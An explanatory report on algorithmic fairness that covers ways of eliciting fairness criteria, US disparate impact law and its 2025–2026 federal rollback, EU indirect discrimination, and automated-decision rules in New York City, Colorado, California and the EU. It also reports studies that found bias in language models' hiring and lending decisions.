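In *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019) ask people to compare pairs of applicants instead of using a distance measure, and turn each answer into a constraint. If someone says that Alice and Bob should be treated about the same, their chances of approval may differ only by a small tolerance. If someone says that Alice should be at least as likely to get a loan as Bob, a model that gives her a 55% chance and him a 70% chance breaks the constraint by 15 points. An algorithm then searches for the most accurate model that meets the constraints. Jung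 and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the model will be about as accurate, and meet the constraints about as well, for new people from the same population. The constraints can also be combined with group criteria such as equal error rates. The researchers tried the method on people's judgments about COMPAS defendants.

*Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani et al., 2019) introduced metric elicitation, which asks people to compare whole systems. Suppose an official thinks that failing to detain someone who will reoffend is between 1 and 17 times as bad as detaining someone who won't. A researcher describes two systems. The second misses 10 fewer reoffenders than the first but wrongly detains 90 more people. If the official prefers the first, the ratio must be below 9. The next comparison tests a ratio of 5, and each answer halves the range.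 After four answers, the ratio might lie between 4 and 5. The court would then minimize total harm, as this official sees it, by detaining people whose risk of reoffending is above a threshold between 17% and 20%.

This method assumes that the official has a stable ratio to discover. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that people always have one. He draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang's example of someone who finds neither apple pie nor lemon sorbet tastier. If the two were equally tasty, adding whipped cream to the pie should make it tastier than the sorbet, but often it doesn't. Chang concludes that the desserts are "on a par", meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equal. So picking the pie doesn't show that someone ranks it at least as high as the sorbet.

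Goodman argues that some conceptions of fairness are on a par in the same way, so people have to commit to one before a machine can apply it. A researcher can partly test for this. Suppose an official cannot choose between two systems, and still cannot choose after one of them is changed to make slightly fewer mistakes of each kind. This suggests that no single ratio describes the official's view, although the official might just not care about small differences. Researchers using elicitation also have to decide whom to ask, because a defendant and a crime victim might both answer consistently and arrive at different ratios.

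### The case for writing the criterion down

Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth, who worked on the elicitation method with Jung, argue in *The Ethical Algorithm* (2019) that designers should define fairness precisely enough to build it into the algorithm. People can then see how much accuracy they would give up for more fairness and choose a trade-off. Polonski also thinks engineers need a precise conception of fairness before they can teach it to a machine. He would collect people's judgments as training data only after someone had defined what to measure.

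Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein (2018) argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that discrimination can be easier to investigate when an algorithm is involved than when a manager decides alone. A manager who discriminates may hide the reason or not know it. The designer of an algorithm has to choose an outcome to predict and data to train on, and investigators can examine those choices and rerun the system with different inputs. They can do this only if the organization keeps its records and gives them access.

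Jiang and colleagues give two reasons for learning from examples. The first is that written principles often conflict in real situations, as when someone lies to protect a loved one's feelings. This is a good reason not to expect one formula to settle every case. The second is that choosing the principles gives researchers a great deal of moral discretion, which collecting many other people's judgments should reduce. This reason is weaker, because the researchers still decide whose judgments to collect and about what. Delphi's crowdworkers were mainly educated white Americans, and the model wrongly classified eating with the left hand in India as normal.

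A written criterion embeds values too. Card and Smith argue that no way of valuing outcomes is universally acceptable, and that advocating one is a political act. Choosing equal opportunity, for instance, means treating wrongly refusing good borrowers as the harm that matters. People who object to that choice can see it and propose another. In a learned model, the choice is spread over thousands of answers, and an affected person may have no way to find it.

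The paired tests support this argument for criteria. By checking a stated condition, researchers found bias in Claude 4 Sonnet's hiring decisions that nobody could have found by reading its reasons. A model trained on people's judgments can agree with them while sharing their prejudices, so it still needs an outside test of this kind, even if its developers never gave it a criterion.

### What a formula leaves out

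In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Selbst, boyd and colleagues object that fairness research often treats the algorithm as the whole system. A risk score might meet every criterion its designer chose and still lead to unfair detention if judges respond to it differently for different defendants, as Albright found with bail decisions in Kentucky. Selbst and colleagues also warn that a definition of fairness that suits one setting may not suit another. Testing the final decisions as well as the scores would catch the problem Albright found, but it would not show whether the court should detain people when supervision would be enough.

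A criterion can also miss harm within the decision it covers. In the mortgage study, Mistral-7B denied applications from minority and white neighborhoods at almost the same rate, so it would come close to passing a test based on denials alone. But when it denied both versions of an application, it usually gave more reasons for the minority-neighborhood version. Applicants use those reasons to decide what to fix before applying again, so a longer list gives them more to fix. Agarwal and colleagues found this difference only because they compared the reasons as well as the decisions.

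## What counts as evidence of discrimination in law?

A designer who has chosen a fairness criterion may still have to defend the system in court, under rules that predate most of these criteria. US law recognizes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, for example by subtracting points from women's scores. Under disparate impact, a neutral practice is unlawful if it burdens a protected group without sufficient justification, even if nobody intended the harm.

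The Supreme Court adopted the theory of disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for its better jobs. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because neither requirement was significantly related to doing the jobs well.

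### From a disparity to a violation

Congress wrote the theory into Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department office that advises federal agencies on the law, sets out the steps of a case:

1. The plaintiff shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
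2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

An auditor can help show a disparity by comparing selection rates, but the plaintiff also has to connect the disparity to a specific practice. In *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery pointed out that most cannery workers were nonwhite and most other employees were white. The Supreme Court held that this comparison was not enough without evidence that a specific hiring practice had caused the difference. A score with a fixed threshold is easier to challenge than a manager's habits because the practice is easier to identify.

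An employer also can't excuse a discriminatory screen by correcting the totals later. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black and 80% of white candidates for promotion passed a written test. The state then promoted 23% of all the Black candidates and 14% of all the white ones. The Supreme Court still let Black candidates who had failed the test pursue their claim. An employer whose software rejects too many qualified women therefore can't excuse it by having interviewers choose more of the women who remain.

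Employers usually justify a practice with evidence that it predicts good work. Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, argue that this defense may be easy to make for a learned model, since developers build such models to find whatever predicts the outcome. The defense then depends largely on which outcome they chose. An employer using the pymetrics scores, for instance, would still have to show that resembling current employees predicts good performance.

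### The four-fifths rule

Congress never specified how large a disparity has to be. In 1978, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. These include the four-fifths rule, which California had used since 1972. Investigators generally treat an impact ratio as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 0.8, but not if it is higher.

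Investigators use the rule to decide where to look, but it does not define unlawful impact. An employer with a ratio of 0.6 wins if it can justify the practice and nobody has a better alternative. Under the Guidelines, smaller differences can also count when they are both statistically and practically significant, so an employer with a ratio of 0.9 can lose.

The impact ratio can mislead when numbers are small. If an employer interviews three of ten men and two of ten women, the ratio is 0.67, but interviewing one more woman would raise it to 1. With large numbers, a ratio can pass the four-fifths rule even when the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. This was the case at pymetrics, where Black applicants had a ratio of 0.90 across all positions, based on millions of applications. That pooled figure could also hide positions with a much lower ratio. Because the ratio doesn't account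 for sample size, courts also look at significance tests, which estimate how likely chance alone would be to produce a gap at least as large.

Results also depend on whether the auditor compares pass rates or failure rates. If 98% of white applicants and 90% of Black applicants pass a screen, the impact ratio is 0.92, well above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. But Black applicants fail five times as often, at 10% compared with 2%.

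### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Plaintiffs who challenged a written test had to propose some other way of choosing people. A learned model usually has many possible alternatives, because developers can fit different formulas to the same records with nearly the same accuracy, and those formulas may select different people. A search for a less discriminatory model typically works like this:

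1. Train many versions of the model, dropping or replacing inputs, changing settings, or adding a penalty for unequal selection rates.
2. Measure each version's accuracy and impact ratio on people whose records were not used in training.
3. Among the versions accurate enough for the business, choose the one with the smallest disparity.
4. Test that version on new data, since the best of several hundred versions probably owes part of its result to luck.

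Suppose that a search at the invented lender turns up two alternatives to its current model:

| Model | Right decisions | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | 800 of 1,000 | 0.76 |
| Uses rent payments instead of months in current job | 800 of 1,000 | 0.85 |
| Also penalizes unequal approval rates in training | 780 of 1,000 | 0.93 |

If the results hold up on new applicants, the lender has little reason to refuse the model that uses rent payments. The other alternative is harder to judge because it makes 20 more mistakes, and "equally effective" has no numerical threshold. For example, Upstart, an online lending platform, and Relman Colfax, a law firm that monitored its model, finished their work in 2024 without agreeing on how much accuracy a lender should give up for a smaller disparity.

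Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that companies should have a duty to search for less discriminatory alternatives, since these so often exist. Companies do seem better able to search than rejected applicants, who rarely have the necessary data or code, but Title VII puts the burden of identifying an alternative on the plaintiff. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas conclude in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that no purely quantitative definition will work, partly because a model can look accurate and fair on past cases and then fail on new ones. Courts would have to judge whether a company's search was reasonable.

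### When the correction is itself discrimination

Developers who run such a search need to know people's race or sex, and they choose a model partly because of its effect on a group. Whether this is disparate treatment depends on how they use the information.

The riskiest way to use group membership in hiring is to set a different cutoff for each group. The 1991 law forbids employers to adjust employment test scores, or use different cutoffs, on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Hardt and colleagues achieve equal opportunity by setting a separate threshold for each group, so a US employer could measure that criterion but probably could not use their method to meet it. Including race in the formula, as the car insurer did in the example from Kusner and colleagues, is also risky, because changing a person's race would change that person's result. Comparing several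 models by their effects and then using one that ignores group membership is easier to defend.

The leading case is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters an exam for promotion to lieutenant. The pass rates were 58% for white candidates, 32% for Black candidates and 20% for Hispanic candidates. Fearing a disparate impact suit, the city threw out the results, and white and Hispanic firefighters who had passed sued. The Supreme Court held that the city had committed disparate treatment, because it lacked a "strong basis in evidence" for thinking it would have lost the suit it feared. In addition to pass-rate ratios far below 0.8, the city needed strong evidence that the exam was not job related or that it had refused an equally good alternative.

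The Court added that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair chance. A company that compares models before using any of them is therefore in a better position than one that replaces a model after seeing whom it selected. The Office of Legal Counsel is stricter and considers even a race-neutral change intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. If courts agreed, Group A applicants might have a claim against the invented lender for switching to rent payments in order to approve more of Group B.

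On 29 June 2026 the EEOC rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action. According to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026), a law firm's summary, employers can no longer cite good-faith reliance on the guidelines as a defense.

### Federal agencies withdraw

President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 on 23 April 2025 to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in *Executive Order 14281*, a summary by the law firm Taft). Chang (2026) notes that the order directs agencies to give such enforcement a low priority and expressly includes Title VII. The president cannot repeal a statute, so the order has mainly affected what agencies investigate and which guidance they keep.

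The EEOC stopped investigating complaints based only on disparate impact on 30 September 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition*. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel told the agency that its guidelines were unconstitutional. Under the office's opinion, an employer could justify a practice by showing that it is rational or helpful for a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests and background checks would be presumed job related. The office objected that the Uniform Guidelines call for far more, including 34 "essential" items of documentation for a study of whether a test predicts performance.

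The opinion's main argument is that the threat of liability pushes employers to make decisions based on race, and *Ricci* shows that this pressure is real. But employers can often reduce a disparity by dropping a requirement that has little to do with the job, without treating anyone differently because of race. The proposed test of justification is also hard to reconcile with the 1991 law, in which Congress tried to restore the meaning "business necessity" had before *Wards Cove* weakened it.

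The two sides also disagree about the purpose of the theory. The Office of Legal Counsel sees it as a way to expose hidden intent, and notes that Duke Power introduced a test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, sees it in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* as a way to find out whether a screen measures what a job requires, and considers it one of the few existing checks on hiring software. Burrows has the better case for automated decisions, because a model can exclude qualified people through patterns that neither the vendor nor the employer knows about, and looking for hidden intent would not uncover those patterns.

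The EEOC also plans to rescind the Uniform Guidelines, and with them the federal four-fifths rule. The law firm Ogletree Deakins reported in July that the agency was aiming for a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027. The proposal went to the White House for review in October, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Liability and the employer's defense would both remain in the statute, but employers would lose the standard method for proving that defense. Ogletree Deakins thinks courts may still find the Guidelines' principles persuasive.

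Evidence of disparities may also become scarcer. On 8 December 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex each year (NPR, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*, 2026). The agency used these reports to look for signs of discrimination, although they could not establish selection rates because they covered only employees, not rejected applicants.

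The change went further in lending, where the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rewrote the binding regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Since 1977, the regulation had included an "effects test" for neutral practices that harm a protected group. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the CFPB removed the test in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026, although most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change. The rule states that the Act does not allow disparate impact claims. It is unclear whether courts will agree, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. Mortgage lenders have a separate reason for caution, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows such claims.

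### Who can still sue

Workers can still bring disparate impact cases under Title VII themselves. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion binds only the EEOC, and no court had considered its reading of the law when the National Law Review's *The Death of Disparate Impact?* appeared in July 2026. But private plaintiffs have fewer resources than a federal agency, and a rejected applicant may not know that software made the decision.

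States can fill part of the gap. In September 2026, 14 attorneys general issued the *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, in which they defend disparate impact as constitutional and insist that neither the president nor federal agencies can rewrite laws passed by Congress. The guidance creates no new obligations, but in it the attorneys general warn companies that their states will keep enforcing existing law. New Jersey has gone further by adopting rules that apply disparate impact to online application screening and facial analysis, according to JD Supra's *New Jersey AG Announces Comprehensive Disparate Impact Rules*. States' power to act may be challenged, because the executive order directs the US attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides such rules, according to the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*.

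The most closely watched private case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company in 2023, alleging that its screening tools had led employers to reject him for more than 100 jobs. Workday argued that it was not his prospective employer. In July 2024 a federal court in California held that a vendor can be liable as an employer's agent (Cooley, *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability*, 2024). The ruling relied heavily on the allegation that employers had delegated rejecting and advancing candidates to Workday's software, according to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*. A vendor whose product only stores applications would be much harder to sue on this theory.

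The court dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims continue. It later allowed notice to be sent to other applicants over 40 whom employers had rejected through Workday since September 2020. The law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary reports that in June 2026 the court let disability claims proceed on the allegation that the software may use stand-ins for disability, such as gaps in employment.

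These rulings determine which claims may go forward, and no court has found that Workday's software discriminates. AI Law Wiki's *Mobley v Workday Inc* listed the case in April as still in discovery, the stage when the parties exchange evidence. The age claims rest on a different statute from Title VII, one that the Office of Legal Counsel expressly excluded from its opinion. If vendors can be liable, plaintiffs may also obtain records covering many employers, where a disparity is easier to detect than in one company's files.

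### Disparity in context: the European approach

EU law has a similar pair of concepts, direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination resembles disparate treatment. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. European judges have no equivalent of the four-fifths rule and give more weight to the circumstances of each case.

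In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the CJEU considered a British rule that let employees complain of unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this condition, an impact ratio of 0.89. The court said this gap did not appear large enough to be evidence of discrimination, but that a smaller gap could be if it persisted for years. British judges later found that the gap had persisted, but that the government had justified the rule.

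Some cases hardly involve rates. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had placed its meters six or seven meters above the ground in a mostly Roma district, too high for customers to read easily, but below two meters elsewhere. The CJEU considered how offensive and stigmatizing the practice was for everyone who lived in the district, which a comparison of selection rates would not show.

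In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell (2021) use the term "contextual equality" for an approach in which judges decide in each case whom to compare, which harms count, how large a gap is too large and what evidence to accept. A developer who builds one comparison and one threshold into a system makes all these decisions in advance, without knowing the facts a judge would consider. Wachter and colleagues conclude that developers should not try to automate the legal judgment.

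Leaving everything to judges may also be a weakness, because courts have often relied on common sense to recognize indirect discrimination, such as when a rule disadvantages part-time workers, most of whom are women. But software can disadvantage people through combinations of facts that nobody would suspect, so the victims may not notice and a judge's intuition may not help.

Their partial answer is a summary statistic, conditional demographic disparity. It compares a protected group's share of the unfavorable decisions with its share of the favorable ones:

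disparity = (group's share of refusals) − (group's share of approvals)

The "conditional" part works as it does in conditional demographic parity. Here is the calculation for Group B at the invented lender, overall and within the two income bands from the earlier example:

| Applicants | Group B's share of refusals | Group B's share of approvals | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 310 of 560 (55%) | 190 of 440 (43%) | 12 points |
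| High income | 30 of 105 (29%) | 70 of 245 (29%) | 0 |
| Other incomes | 280 of 455 (62%) | 120 of 195 (62%) | 0 |

Within a band, the disparity is zero exactly when the groups' selection rates are equal, so the statistic detects the same violations as conditional demographic parity. Wachter and colleagues prefer it because it covers both the people who benefited and those who lost out, as the CJEU recommended in *Seymour-Smith*. They set no threshold for illegality. Companies would report the figures, and judges would interpret them.

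That division of work depends on which figures a company reports. Under EU law, the lender would have to justify treating income as a legitimate reason for the 12-point gap, so a judge needs to see that gap as well as the two income bands.

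## Do laws on automated decisions require tests, notice or human review?

New York City has required employers to publish selection rates by group since July 2023, but most other laws written for automated decisions have different requirements. A law can set a condition that the decisions must meet, require a company to take certain steps, or entitle a person to have someone review their case. An auditor can check the condition using data on the decisions, and can usually check the steps using the company's documents. It is harder to check whether a reviewer considered a case carefully, because careful and careless reviews can produce the same refusal letter.

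| Law | Bias testing | Notice | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Yearly audit with no passing score | Before use | Not required |
| Colorado's 2026 act | Not required | Before use and after an adverse outcome | On request, if commercially reasonable |
| California's privacy rules | No set test | Before use | An opt-out or a human appeal, with exceptions |
| The EU's data protection law | No set test | When collecting data | On request, for most fully automated decisions |
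| The EU's AI Act | Developers must look for bias, with no numerical limit | When using the system on people | Staff oversee the system, but individuals have no right to a review |

### New York City's published audits

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates for a job or promotion. An employer may use the software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using it.

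The audit mostly consists of impact ratios. The auditor calculates them for men and women, for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, which can reveal a gap that appears only among Black women, for example. The auditor compares selection rates if the tool selects people, or "scoring rates" if it scores them. A group's scoring rate is the share of its members who score above the median for everyone in the data.

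An impact ratio based on the median score can hide a gap in who gets interviews. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a job, and 250 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, and 70 of them are men, then 14% of men and 6% of women get interviews. The impact ratio at that cutoff is 0.43, but the published audit would still show a ratio of 1.

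The audit also leaves out age and disability, two of the characteristics at issue in the Workday case, and the auditor may exclude any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The audit doesn't test whether high scorers do the job well. An employer that has never used a tool can rely on an audit based on other employers' applicants, who may differ from its own. The law sets no passing score, so an employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although rejected applicants could cite the figure in a discrimination suit.

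Employers can often avoid the audit. Under the city's rules, the law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to override other conclusions. The law does not cover an employer that says its recruiters weigh the score equally with experience and education, and outsiders cannot easily check how much weight the recruiters give the score.

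For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer that posted nothing may not use such software or may have decided that the law doesn't cover it.

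The city has found few violations. The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) reports that the responsible city department received only two complaints between July 2023 and June 2025. Three quarters of the state auditors' test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the right department. The department found one case of noncompliance at the 32 companies it checked, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

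The impact ratio is easy to calculate and check, so these problems come mainly from the law's narrow coverage and weak enforcement. Requiring every employer that uses such software to register it, for example, would at least show which employers must have an audit.

### Colorado's repealed duty of care

Colorado tried a broader approach in a 2024 act that required developers of high-risk systems, and the organizations using them, to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Those organizations would also have had to assess the systems' impact and run a program to manage the risks, and developers would have had to supply the documentation needed for the assessments. The act set no limit on how large a disparity could be, so a court would have judged a company partly by whether it had followed these steps.

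The duty never took effect. xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, sued Colorado's attorney general on 9 April 2026, less than three months before the act was due to take effect. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026), the US Justice Department joined the case and argued that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The parties then agreed to pause enforcement.

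On 14 May 2026 Colorado's governor signed Senate Bill 26-189, which replaced the state's AI Act. The bill had passed the Senate by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act, publishes draft rules* (2026) reports that the new act drops the earlier one's duty of care, impact assessments and risk-management programs.

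Law firms and reporters disagree about how far the pause in enforcement extended. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* describes protection from penalties for violations in general, while Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* mentions only a promise not to enforce the act against xAI. The lawsuit may not be over. The court anticipated new legislation in its order, and according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026), xAI has 28 days after the state adopts final rules to ask for an injunction. But without the duty of care, the law probably gives xAI much less to challenge on equal protection grounds.

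### What Colorado requires instead

The new act applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 in areas including jobs, housing, lending, education and public benefits. Organizations must tell people when they use an automated system in these decisions. If the result is adverse, the organization has 30 days to describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. People can then have incorrect personal data corrected, such as a wrong income figure on a loan application, but not opinions, predictions or scores.

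The person can also ask for the human review described earlier, by a trained reviewer who has authority to change the decision. That reviewer needs enough information to understand the output's purpose and limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it. The developer doesn't have to reveal its source code or the model's internal values.

The act does not require anyone to compare results across groups. A lender could notify every applicant, correct every error and review every contested refusal, and still wrongly refuse twice as many good borrowers from one group as from another. State discrimination law still applies, and complying with the new act is no defense against it. Developers and the organizations using their systems share liability according to fault, and a contract generally cannot shift one company's responsibility for its own discrimination to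 the other.

The act treats insurers as compliant if they are subject to an older state law that prohibits unfair discrimination by their models. It excludes technologies used for fraud prevention, which might leave out a system that selects benefit claims for investigation. That would be a serious gap, because people under investigation may never learn why the system selected them.

Only the attorney general can enforce the act. Until 2030, the office must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, unless the violation is knowing or repeated. The Colorado General Assembly set aside $46,190 for the act's first fiscal year, assuming the attorney general's department would need 0.4 of an additional full-time employee. With so little extra staff, the department will probably depend heavily on complaints, which tend to come from people who already suspect something went wrong.

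### How much attention is a review?

The attorney general must adopt rules by the day the act takes effect. An August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would define the right to a review in much more detail. Where feasible, the reviewer could not be the original decision-maker or that person's subordinate. Managers could not steer the result, and the reviewer could not use another automated system. The organization would have 45 days to respond with reasons specific to the affected person's evidence.

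The draft also lists factors for deciding whether a review is "commercially reasonable", including the severity of the harm, whether it can be reversed, the cost of the review, the organization's size and the supply of qualified reviewers. No single factor is decisive, and the organization has to prove that a review would be unreasonable. If the decision severely and irreversibly denies someone a basic need such as housing, the draft presumes that a review is reasonable.

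In one of the draft's examples, a property manager will not renew a tenant's lease. The system counted past rental violations, but its records did not show that investigators had cleared the tenant of some of them. Rerunning the system on the same records would not help, so the reviewer would have to consider the tenant's new evidence. Individual review is well suited to correcting this kind of error.

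In another example, a shop refuses someone a store credit card because their credit score is below its cutoff. The reviewer confirms that the system worked as designed and can stop without examining the underlying evidence. This review would not reveal whether the cutoff excludes many reliable borrowers from one group. It also fits poorly with the statute, under which a reviewer considers relevant, available primary evidence.

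The draft would require organizations to record who conducted each review, what evidence that person had, whether they changed the result, and why. An investigator could use these records to calculate how often each reviewer overturns decisions. A rate near zero would raise suspicion, but someone would have to re-examine a sample of the cases to determine whether the reviewer was careless or the decisions were sound.

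### Objections from both sides

The department revised the draft on 6 October, so some of these details may have changed. Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, that the revised section on human review still requires more than the statute does. The Chamber also wants at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of companies' obligations. The attorney general has offered only to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt.

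The Chamber also objects to the October draft's test for whether a system influenced a decision at all. The draft presumes influence if the output was about the person, the decision-maker looked at it, and the final decision was consistent with it. A company could rebut the presumption with evidence that the reviewer had independently considered substantial information. Crenshaw argues that the test confuses correlation with causation, since a careful reviewer will often agree with an accurate system.

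The university admissions experiment supports part of this argument. Showing officers a different score barely changed whom they admitted, so an officer's decision could match the score without depending on it. But the company, unlike a rejected applicant, has the records needed to show that its reviewers worked independently. Asking reviewers whether the score affected them would not be enough, because participants in the résumé experiment followed even recommendations they considered poor. A presumption that the company can rebut is therefore reasonable, especially since its main consequences are notice, explanation and a chance at review.

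The Chamber would also rather disclose the kinds of data behind a score than the score itself, because people might use scores to work out how a model operates and then manipulate its results. This is a valid concern for fraud detection. But the score is often what a rejected tenant or borrower most needs to see, and one person's score reveals little about the model.

Consumer groups think the rules are too weak. EPIC, a US privacy organization, and two other groups called the draft a positive step but told the department that some provisions would let companies evade responsibility. The store-card example partly supports that complaint, because a company could meet its duty by confirming that the system had applied the company's own rule, even if the applicant wanted to challenge the rule itself.

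### California's test of human involvement

California's privacy rules also take effect on 1 January 2027, but they cover fewer systems. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that they apply only when a system's output replaces human decision-making, which means that the business decides without "human involvement". A person counts as involved only if they:

1. know how to interpret and use the output,
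2. review and analyze the output and any other relevant information, and
3. have authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The rules apply when an employer automatically rejects everyone who scores below 0.5, because no person is involved in the decision. They probably do not apply if a recruiter first reads each application and is free to disagree with the score. Colorado's law would cover both cases as long as the score affected the result and was more than a trivial factor.

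California's approach encourages companies to add a qualified person to the process, but it does so by letting them avoid the other duties. The studies of human review found that a person with authority and relevant information may still follow a biased recommendation. The three-part test is therefore better at detecting a reviewer in name only than at showing that a real reviewer makes decisions fairer.

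A covered business must tell people in advance how it will use the system. It must also either let them opt out in favor of another process or let them appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. According to Zweifel-Keegan, a business doesn't have to offer either option for a tool it uses solely to assess someone's ability to perform in a job or an educational program, if the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.

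This exemption makes a right to human attention depend on how the system performs. For example, an employer using the pymetrics scores would need some basis for saying that the scores predict good work and that the resulting disparities were lawful. The exemption sets no numerical standard for either condition, and applicants denied an appeal would have trouble testing the employer's claims. The exemption would be easier to trust if employers had to publish the evidence they relied on.

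A separate set of California employment rules, in force since October 2025, doesn't require testing either but gives companies another reason to do it. When someone brings a discrimination claim over an automated system, the quality and results of any bias testing can count for or against the employer. An employer that never tested may find it harder to defend itself.

### Europe's right to a person

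Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, has given people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when the person explicitly consents, or when EU or national law authorizes it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

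The word "solely" in Article 22 creates the same incentive as California's test. European data protection authorities have said that a company cannot avoid the article through token human involvement, and that the person reviewing the decision must have the authority and competence to change it. Under the SCHUFA ruling, a credit agency also cannot avoid the article by leaving the final refusal to a lender that "draws strongly" on the score.

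In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment. The CJEU held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but showing her how different data would have changed the result might help.

Such an explanation can help someone find a mistake in their own case, but it cannot show whether the system makes more mistakes about one group than another. Article 22 does not require a company to measure this.

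### The AI Act and the missing number

The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring a test. Its list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits. Developers of these systems must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. Their technical documentation must describe how they tested the system, including the metrics they used to assess potentially discriminatory impacts.

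Developers must also design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers need to understand its limitations, stay aware of automation bias, and be able to disregard or override an output. The organization using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties concern oversight of the whole system and do not entitle a rejected applicant to a new decision by a person. The act does give people a right to an explanation of many decisions that significantly affect them.

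None of these duties applies yet to the systems that matter most here. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. The duties were delayed partly because the technical standards meant to explain them were not ready.

The EU AI Act sets no numerical limit on a gap between groups, so technical standards matter. If a developer follows a European standard that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, regulators presume that the developer meets the duties the standard covers. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, have been working on a standard for managing bias, known as prEN 18283. The act does not require this standard to contain a threshold. An international technical report on bias, ISO/IEC TR 24027 (2021), describes measures such as demographic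 parity and equalized odds but does not specify which of them a system has to meet.

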